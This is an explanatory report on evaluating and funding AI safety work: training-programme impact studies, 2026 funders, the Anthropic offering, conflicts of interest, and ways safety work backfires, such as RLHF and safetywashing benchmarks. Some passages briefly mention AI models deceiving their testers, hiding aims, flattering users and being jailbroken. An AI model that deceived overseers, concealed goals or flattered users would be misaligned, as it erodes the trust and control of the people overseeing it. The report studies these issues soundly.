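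The guess is reasonable, but it rests on only eight people out of 101, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 15%. It also depends on judging what people would otherwise have done from their publications. This misses people who do useful work without publishing, so the estimate could be too low as well as too high. A commenter objected that the camps had differed too much to treat them as one programme. The authors replied that this was why they relied on the three online camps, which had a similar format.

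A 2022 online course on alignment, part of what is now BlueDot's work, had a similar result. Of the 342 people it admitted, 18 were already working on AI safety, and by early 2024, 123 were. All but 20 of the 105 newcomers had expressed interest in a safety career when they applied. The organisers believe that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. By that estimate, the course brought at most 6% of its students into the field, at a cost of at least £7,500 for each person brought in.

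Interest in AI safety grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some of the 20 people who changed careers after the course might have done so without it. Following up with the 108 applicants who didn't get a place could have shown how often that happened.

### The quality-adjusted research year

Simply counting recruits gives a first-year student the same weight as a leading professor. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models meant to compare all kinds of recruits on one scale. The unit was the quality-adjusted research year, defined as one year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

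The models adjusted for differences from this standard. A year of a professor's work counted as ten standard years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as 0.1. Work on a topic ten times as relevant counted ten times as much. Each year of delay reduced the value of research by 20%, and the models also allowed for people leaving AI research.

In the simplest worked example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The gain is

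10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years,

or 58 per $1 million. This example leaves out the 20% discount for delay. With it, the 58 years of work would be worth less than three years of work done today, and the result would fall to about 2.9 research years per $1 million.

The full models produced the following estimates, including one for simply paying a very productive scientist to work on safety for a year.

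| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a leading conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a leading conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

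In its model of the social event, the Center for AI Safety assumed that attending would make guests' research about 25% more relevant to safety, according to a reader who examined the code. This came to roughly half a research year per guest, which the reader found surprising for one event. The Center had obtained such numbers by asking practitioners what they believed. It conceded that this was "not a robust method" and that future studies should compare participants' research records with those of a control group. It called most of the assumptions in its models of student programmes first-pass guesses.

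How much to discount later research matters as much. The Center for AI Safety explained that someone who thinks research loses 20% of its value each year would trade one year of research today for six years of research eight years from now. Someone who thinks research gains 20% a year, because later researchers can study more advanced models, would trade it for 0.23 years of research at that later date. These two people would disagree by a factor of 26 about the value of a programme for students, even if they agreed on everything else.

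The models also let people check each other's estimates. One of the AI Safety Camp assessors first estimated that the camp produced 333 research years per $1 million. After another commenter pointed out the discount and the low weight for engineers, he cut the figure to about 75. He added that a three-year delay before the recruits started work would halve that. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a few guesses can decide which programme looks best.

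### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. By the specialist's count, at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
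| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| The weaknesses of its method, next to the headline figure | 2 |

The most impressive figures tended to come with the least explanation. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. BlueDot reported that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates.

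AI Safety Camp, one of the least well-funded programmes, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thinks the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. This is plausible, and it suggests that the main funders weren't requiring programmes to publish evidence in order to get support.

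An outsider can't tell from this evidence whether a programme changes careers or is good at choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. The evidence also doesn't show that the programmes fail.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

The specialist's remedy uses the people whom programmes turn away. An applicant who scores 70 and just gets in is probably very similar to one who scores 69 and just misses. If their careers then differ sharply, the programme is the likeliest reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and they have used it to study research grants and start-up accelerators. For a training programme, it would work as follows:

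1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data, for example full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Take the application scores from past rounds and find the cut-off.
3. Look up what became of applicants on both sides of it. LinkedIn and conference proceedings show much of this, so nobody has to fill in a survey.
4. Check whether the share working in AI safety jumps at the cut-off, beyond any gradual rise with the score.

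Suppose 60% of the applicants just above the admission cut-off work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 50% of those just below. The programme has then raised the share by ten percentage points for these applicants, although its placement rate for them is 60%.

The method assumes that scores are a poor guide to small differences in talent, and some evidence supports this. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, one of the two strongest had initially been rated "below average". To guard against wishful thinking, the specialist also recommends that whoever classifies the careers not know who got in. Programmes collected the scores for admissions, so they may need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use them for research.

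Most programmes are too small to measure their effect alone by comparing applicants just above and just below the admissions cut-off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a study needs nearly 400 people on each side. A programme with ten applicants close to the cut-off on each side would need almost 40 rounds of admissions. If all 17 programmes combined their records, three rounds would be enough for a simple comparison, though estimating how outcomes gradually rise with the admissions score would take more. The pooled result would be an average, which could hide one excellent programme among several useless ones.

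Some programmes also have no single cut-off. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and let the 600 or so top scorers apply to particular mentors. Each mentor then ranked their own applicants, with about 120 places available in total. A study could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first on the waiting list, but it would again have to pool many tiny groups.

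Rejected applicants often go elsewhere. If many of those who narrowly miss a place at MATS join another fellowship, comparing them with those admitted measures how much better MATS is than the alternative. This helps someone deciding whether to fund MATS, but it understates what the fellowships achieve together.

To learn whether an employer would have found somebody equally good, researchers have to ask the employer who else was in the final round, because comparing applicants can't show this. 80,000 Hours has come closest, by reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. MATS also interviewed employers about the talent they need, but presents the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study.

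### How much proof a field in a hurry needs

In response to the audit, Kidd said that funders know more than they publish. He said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never released the results. He also doubted that outsiders would do better, since judging safety research takes expertise that even funders struggle to hire.

Critics replied that choosing between grants is different from measuring what would have happened without them. They added that other donors, applicants and programmes can neither check nor learn from a private evaluation. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be better than a funder's own analysis. He said he would pay for one himself if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could staff such a team.

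Kidd also argued that every cohort matters because he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. A commenter with a background in global health had suggested that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants, which would give much stronger evidence than any survey. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers and insist on choosing their own fellows, that weaker fellows would waste the mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Others worried that a lottery would be unfair to the top applicants, though one commenter thought it would be fair if the programme explained the rules in advance and admitted that its rankings were mostly noise.

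Kidd's objections are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but they apply much less to the cut-off comparison, which uses admissions decisions that programmes have already made. Looking up 800 careers at 15 minutes each would take about 200 hours, a small expense next to $70 million.

Kidd also argued that counting placements misses the main aim of MATS, which is to get strong people into safety work sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. MATS had already argued something similar in the discussion of Arb Research's assessment, saying that faster training is valuable in itself because training a researcher takes a long time and depends on a small number of mentors. The auditor answered that speed is easy to measure, since a study could record how long people on each side of the cut-off took to find their first safety job.

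The quality of people's work in the field is harder to measure. As Kidd pointed out, people still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was good for safety, so a study that counted jobs or papers could make the wrong programmes look successful.

A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, expects the best three of 15 participants to have more impact than the other 12 combined, but the cut-off comparison measures only the effect on the fifteenth. The audit's author replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make less difference to them.

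That reply is convincing about whether people enter the field but not about what they do there. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing safety research on a grant before MATS, so a study of who enters the field would show no effect from the programme in his case and would miss its part in the founding of Apollo Research. The cut-off comparison can help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but deciding whether the programme should exist at all also requires detailed histories of its most successful alumni, including what they were planning before they applied.

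Kidd said MATS was preparing a new analysis of its impact. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, which included a response rate and the full cost of each outcome. The assessment still had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

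## Founding, running and funding safety organisations

Graduates of training programmes need organisations to work for, and somebody has to start, manage and fund those organisations. An organisation needs both people and money, and more of one helps little when it lacks the other. For example, another $100,000 would do little for a research group that has $2 million in the bank and a manager's post that has been empty for nine months, but it would greatly help a group that has four strong applicants and can afford to hire only one.

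### Where people are scarce and where money is

The field as a whole seems to be shorter of people than of money. Manifund, a platform where projects publicly ask donors for money, lists the main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The 2026 estimates for 13 of them add up to about $1.85 billion. At $300,000 a person, that would pay about 6,200 people for a year, and the field has only a few thousand. The comparison is rough, because some of the money goes to biosecurity, policy work and computing power, and some is counted twice.

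In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. It has published a list of projects it wants and is offering grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Small projects have the opposite problem. A new scheme called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33, at about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 at that average would have cost about $1.8 million, or a thousandth of what the main funders expect to give this year.

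This is partly because few people choose the grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of the field's publications on hiring, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they handled the whole $1.85 billion, each would have to place between $31 million and $62 million a year, which leaves little time for a $30,000 proposal. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says that when the organisation isn't doing something useful, it's often because nobody has had time to think about it.

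### Managers and operations staff

Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, hiring and offices. If ten researchers each spend a fifth of their time on this work, the organisation loses two researchers' worth of research. A head of operations who takes over three quarters of it restores 1.5 researchers' worth, and may also allow the organisation to hire two more researchers. Żurek thinks vacancies at this level can stop an organisation from growing at all.

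A shortage of managers also limits hiring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations turn away promising juniors because they lack senior people to supervise them. A manager who can supervise four juniors therefore lets an organisation hire four more. Managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so their jobs should be easier to fill than they are.

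The think tank IAPS struggled to find someone to help run its oversubscribed fellowship, which shows how lopsided the supply is. Żurek gives several reasons. Most newcomers learn how the field works through fellowships, but these select for research skill, so good organisers often can't get in and have to rely on personal connections. Research also tends to pay better. And employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, while most candidates are either junior or don't much care about AI risk.

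Żurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving. But Benjamin Todd told Qureshi that surveys by 80,000 Hours had found much the same, with many organisations naming management, accounting and hiring as bottlenecks.

Some critics think employers have created much of the shortage themselves. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* blames a strong preference for hiring insiders. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. Żurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety and effective altruism, but a reader pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. Żurek answered an earlier version of this complaint by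 saying that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no professional community and their job titles rarely mention field-building.

The critics are probably right about jobs in finance, events and personnel, where a capable newcomer can learn about AI risk while working. An employer that has left an operations job open for six months waiting for an insider could have hired an experienced outsider and spent three of those months teaching them about the field. The critics are less convincing about jobs that involve judging which research to support.

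### Founders

People usually judge the impact of taking a job by asking how well the runner-up would have done it. A founder creates new jobs, so the question is instead whether somebody else would have started something similar, and how much later.

Żurek guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. The review found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, though it gives reasons to suspect they are. A founder takes on more risk than a researcher without clearly gaining pay or status. Incubators, which help people start organisations, also look for credibility, which in this field comes mostly from research, so many would-be founders with other backgrounds may never get an interview.

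Money for founders has become much easier to find. BlueDot Impact, which once only taught courses, now offers $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project and usually decides in about four weeks. Halcyon Futures, an incubator, gives nonprofits up to $3 million. If the number of good new organisations barely rises over the next year or two, that will be fairly strong evidence that the field lacks founders rather than money.

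### How Apollo Research began

Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, had a team before it had funding or administrative support. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues he had met at MATS launched it in May 2023 to study whether AI models deceive the people who test them.

Rethink Priorities, a larger nonprofit, acted as Apollo's fiscal sponsor. It lent the new group its legal status and handled much of the administration, so Apollo didn't have to build a back office first. This arrangement partly eases the shortage of operations staff, because one experienced team can serve several young organisations.

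Hobbhahn credits MATS for Apollo's existence. Jesse Hoogland, who leads another research group, Timaeus, said its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

Even if Hobbhahn is right, some of Apollo's work would have been done without it. Suppose Apollo produced 10 units of value a year for its first three years, and without it another group would have started the same work 18 months later at the same pace. Apollo's counterfactual impact over the three years would then be 15 units, not 30.

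MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation. An estimate of the value of founding one should average over all of these organisations, including any that closed or achieved little, rather than rely on Apollo alone.

### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

The table gives Manifund's estimates. The 2026 figures are partly targets, and the figure for Coefficient Giving covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics.

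| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
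| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Not published | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Did not exist | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
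| Five smaller funders | Various | About $17 million | About $53 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The 2026 share is probably even lower for AI alone, because that year's figure includes more work on other risks. The field is becoming less dependent on one funder, but mostly because other very large donors have arrived.

### What one more donation changes

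A donor who gives $10,000 to a research group may not add $10,000 to its budget. If a large funder had planned to cover whatever the group couldn't raise elsewhere, that funder can now give $10,000 less and spend the savings on something else, which the donor has in effect paid for.

Let v be the good that $1,000 does at the group, w the good it does in the large funder's next-best grant, and f the fraction of the gift by which the large funder reduces its own. The marginal effect of each $1,000 is then

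(1 − f)v + fw.

The table uses v = 10 and w = 4.

| How the large funder responds | f | Effect of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same as before | 0 | 10 |
| Cuts its grant by 80% of the gift | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Cuts its grant by the whole gift | 1 | 4 |
| Adds a dollar for every dollar given | −1 | 16 |

The last row resembles Tallinn's offer to give Lightcone Commons $10 million if other funders also gave $10 million. The effect is 16 rather than 20 because the matching money would otherwise have done some good elsewhere. If the large funder would have given it to the same group anyway, the match adds no money and can only encourage others to give.

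The value of w is hard to estimate, and donors often ignore it. A funder that can't find enough good projects may keep the spare money for years, which makes w small for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Estimating f is easier, because a donor can ask the group what its main funder would do about a shortfall.

### What a small donor can do

Many big funders don't want small gifts. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons asks donors to consider at least $50,000. Someone with $500 can give through Manifund, either directly to a project or to a regrantor, who chooses grants on donors' behalf. The Transformative AI Fund, which makes early-stage grants, also takes public donations.

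Small donors have an advantage where f is close to zero. Żurek notes that Coefficient Giving's position stops it from funding whole groups of projects. Small donors can also support people they know well who don't yet have a record to show a professional grantmaker. A donor who has watched a student run a reading group for two years may know more about the student's reliability than an application could convey.

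There is now less need for small donors to cover minor expenses, because BlueDot makes small grants quickly. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and decisions took five days on average. A small donor who wants to pay for a student's travel or computing should first ask whether the student has applied to BlueDot.

Many small donors can give an organisation a broad base of funding, which large funders can't. An evaluator that receives $500 a year from each of 2,000 people has an income of $1 million that no single donor can take away. Raising money this way takes more staff time than writing one proposal, so it makes most sense for groups that need to criticise powerful companies.

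### Donating from a high salary or doing the work

An engineer earns $500,000 a year at an ordinary software company and could donate $150,000 of it. A safety organisation would pay the same engineer $300,000, the middle of the range that SFF's operating company advertises for engineers. Whether it is better to donate or take the job depends largely on q, the chance that the organisation can find another qualified person for a post it can afford. In this example, that person is assumed to do the job 80% as well.

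If the engineer takes the job, the organisation gains 1 − 0.8q years of the engineer's work. If the engineer donates instead, the money pays for half of another post, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8q, or 0.4q, years of that work.

| Chance of finding somebody else | Gain from taking the job | Gain from donating $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 83% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

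Donating is better than taking the job when qualified applicants are plentiful, as they often are for junior research posts. Many management posts are hard to fill, which makes taking the job the better choice. The case for donating is weaker if a large funder would have provided the money anyway, and stronger if the organisation is short of money, because paying the engineer's salary would use up funds it needs elsewhere.

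The calculation is very different for some Anthropic employees, because the company matches their gifts of shares three to one. With the match, a gift of $1 million in shares becomes $4 million, enough to fund about 13 posts. Even if the organisations could fill only half of those posts, the gift would pay for more than five years of the engineer's work at the 80% rate. Few people have such shares, and those who do can both give them away and do safety work.

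### The money from Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels through which the company's wealth may reach charities. The table values all three at the offer price.

| Channel | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | About $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares | No timetable |
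| Shares that employees have pledged, plus the company's match | About $66 billion | An outside estimate | By about May 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | About $112 billion | Not legally binding | Mostly by November 2027 |

The dates depend on lock-ups, which are periods after an offering when insiders may not sell. Lock-ups could end sooner if the company's results are well timed. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable money with no deadline for paying it out.

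The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain of the three. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, so together they have pledged about 1.34 billion of them. The value of the pledge depends on the share price, and was roughly $160 billion at the early December price of about $120.

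Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might give to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers displaced by AI. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that groups working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for gifts.

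Leaving out the founders, the first two channels hold about $136 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $136 million a year to today's $1.85 billion, an increase of about 7%. If 10% did, it would add $1.36 billion a year, an increase of nearly three quarters. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

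Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that safety groups had been waiting for this money for some time. If it comes, managers, founders and grantmakers will become even scarcer relative to money. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Żurek doubts that teams can grow much faster without losing quality. Someone who learns to run an organisation or judge proposals during 2027 may therefore contribute more than someone who saves money to donate in 2028.

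### When AI wealth pays for AI safety

A donor whose fortune consists of shares in an AI company has a financial interest in what safety groups find. If a foundation held $10 billion of Anthropic shares and gave an evaluator $5 million a year, a critical report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $100 million, or 20 years of the grant. The evaluator's staff could work this out themselves and feel pressure to soften their findings, even if nobody threatened them.

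Funders have tried several ways to limit this conflict of interest. Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. They haven't publicly named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether its wealth will pay for causes the couple support. If it will, they still have a reason to want a high share price. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default give the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. That separates its interests from the companies' share prices more clearly, but it covers only those investments.

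Astralis goes furthest, by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. This rule excludes the field's fastest-growing source of money, so Astralis is giving up more and more potential funding. The OpenAI Foundation is near the other extreme. Its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, a co-founder of OpenAI runs its work on AI risks, and by November it had not published the list of grants it had been finalising in June.

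The prospect of money hasn't silenced everyone. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. But most of the money has yet to arrive, and people who decide to keep quiet don't appear in news stories. A group that wants others to trust its judgement of Anthropic would do well to publish how much of its budget comes from Anthropic shareholders.

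### Whether a few funders amount to a concentration of control

Coefficient Giving's dominance could weaken some of the checks on the people who direct advanced AI, though it isn't itself a concentration of control, because Coefficient Giving doesn't direct any. Those checks include outside evaluators, researchers and groups that support whistleblowers. If two or three donors could close most of them by withdrawing funding, the checks are weaker than they look. The problem would be worst at Anthropic, where the founders who run the company could also become the main donors to its critics.

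Several funders may get their money from the same donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's supporters. Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's main source of money, and he supplied 46% of SFF's main round in 2026. An organisation with grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons might be relying on Moskovitz's money in all three.

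Some funders involve more people in grant decisions. About 40 people at SFF can each approve fast grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, and Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators. This brings in more opinions, but the donors still make the final decision. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A donor is entitled to do that, but it may make other recipients more cautious about what they say publicly.

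A dominant funder also has advantages. It can afford specialists, act quickly and avoid paying twice for the same work, and one careful funder might do more good than ten careless ones. But its mistakes, or its withdrawal, affect nearly everyone in the field at once. Effective altruists experienced some of this in 2022, when the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their main donors, came to light.

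Organisations can partly protect themselves against losing a donor by keeping reserves and relying less on any one funder. An organisation that has a year's spending in reserve and loses a donor who pays 60% of its budget can carry on unchanged for 20 months. If the donor paid only 20%, it could carry on for five years.

### Shareholders and customers

Owning shares gives an ordinary person very little influence over Anthropic, because the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. Selling them also has little effect, because 100 shares are only about a ten-millionth of those the company offered in November, and another investor buys them. Shareholders can do more by asking questions, since a company that misleads them about its safety record can face legal action.

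Customers can cancel subscriptions. If 100,000 people stopped paying $20 a month, a company would lose $24 million a year, which is 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in its offering. Many of them would also move to a rival that might be no safer.

It is hard to show that either tactic has worked, because companies rarely face one kind of pressure at a time. OpenAI, for example, faced a customer backlash over its Pentagon agreement soon after its employees' open letter. Only the company has the records needed to separate the two, such as why customers left and what managers said about it. A boycott with one specific demand is easier to judge, because outsiders can at least see whether the company meets it.

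## How well-meant work can make matters worse

Work on AI safety can have no effect, or it can leave the world worse off than if nobody had done it. The harm can be hard to notice because the people responsible meant well and often achieved what they set out to do.

### Wasted effort and harmful effort

The sign of an action's impact is positive if the action leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been, and negative if it leaves the world worse.

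Suppose an engineer spends a year building a test for hidden aims in AI models. If no developer uses the test, the engineer has lost only the year and whatever else they could have done with it. But if a developer releases a dangerous model because the test missed its hidden aim, the engineer has done harm, and that harm can be far greater than the loss of a year's work.

A project can have a negative expected impact even if it will probably do no harm. Say it has a 60% chance of no effect, a 30% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 40 units of harm. Its expected impact is 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = −1. Someone who looked at a few such projects might well see only successes and harmless failures.

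### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017. He explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the simplest plausible plans for aligning powerful AI involve people judging what a model does. Most researchers he talked to at the time thought this was impractical. He wanted a working basic version so people could start on the harder problems, such as actions that look good to the judge but aren't.

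OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Christiano thinks human feedback contributed little to that growth, because training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He also argues that others would have developed the method once it mattered commercially. His "wild" guess is that his work on human feedback and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

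A critic who replied to Christiano saw training with human feedback as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of that to human feedback. Christiano put the effect of its release at one to four weeks. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in early 2023, apparently after training without human feedback, the critic took this as evidence that the method had made chatbots fit to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

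If 1,000 people work on safety, losing three days means losing about 8 person-years of preparation, and losing four to eight weeks means losing 77 to 154. To make up for that, the early work on human feedback must have saved safety researchers at least as much time.

If somebody else would have developed training from human feedback anyway, developing it early did less harm, but also less good, because safety researchers would have got the method eventually. Christiano answers that having it early let them move on to the next problem sooner. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work failed on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for better models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends human feedback as real safety research that the company built on to develop later methods such as Constitutional AI, where an AI model does much of the judging. Anthropic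 also sells models trained with these methods.

A saving of 8 person-years seems likely, but 77 or more is harder to believe, given how little researchers could do with their head start. Whether the work did more good than harm therefore depends mostly on how much training with human feedback contributed to ChatGPT's success, which nobody has measured well.

### Companies founded to make AI safer

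An average researcher may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems by only hours, but a company founder can raise billions of dollars and hire hundreds of researchers. At least three of today's frontier AI companies had founders who worried about the technology.

DeepMind started in 2010, and the next year its co-founder Shane Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of this century. Google bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind's success alarmed other people. In a May 2015 email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested using a nonprofit to make the technology belong to the world. They founded OpenAI that December, worried about concentration of control as well as accidents. In a 2016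 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic had a different reason. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers needed a company that could build such models. The company acknowledged the danger of speeding up the technology, and said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research and had at first held back its Claude model from the public.

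One objection to founding a safer AI company is that each company meant to make the race safer became another competitor in it and gave the next founders a reason to start their own. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one of the leading developers wins the race, and 10% if a more careful new company wins. If the new company has a one-in-three chance of winning and its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 16.7% (⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20%). But if the extra competition raises everyone's risk by four percentage points, the overall risk is 20.7%, slightly higher than if the company had stayed out. If the founders overestimated their own care and their company's true risk is 15%, an increase of less than two points would cancel the benefit.

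Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders were already speeding up AI. By the company's account, they had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so some of their work would have gone to a competitor if they hadn't started Anthropic. Anthropic also published rules for handling riskier models before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. But a separate company attracts new investors and gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

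A company's plan to stay behind the leading AI developers can also change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly admitting to a change of policy. Whatever the leaders promised, founders who justify a company by its restraint should expect commercial pressure to weaken it for as long as the company exists.

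### Benchmarks that reassure without reducing risk

Safety work can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Developers often report progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If a model's safety score rises only because the model is more capable, the company may appear to have made it safer without having tried. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this problem and measured how common it was.

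The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the pattern that explained about 70% of the variation in the models' results on 12 ability tests. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

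| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round a model's rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
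| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks in the table behaved much like ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They blamed companies' public relations, researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research.

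Truthfulness still matters, but a high correlation with capability suggests that it will improve anyway, as the benchmark measures it, as models grow. One more person working on it therefore adds less. The correlation is mostly a problem when comparing different models. When researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code and its TruthfulQA score gets worse, greater capability can't explain the change.

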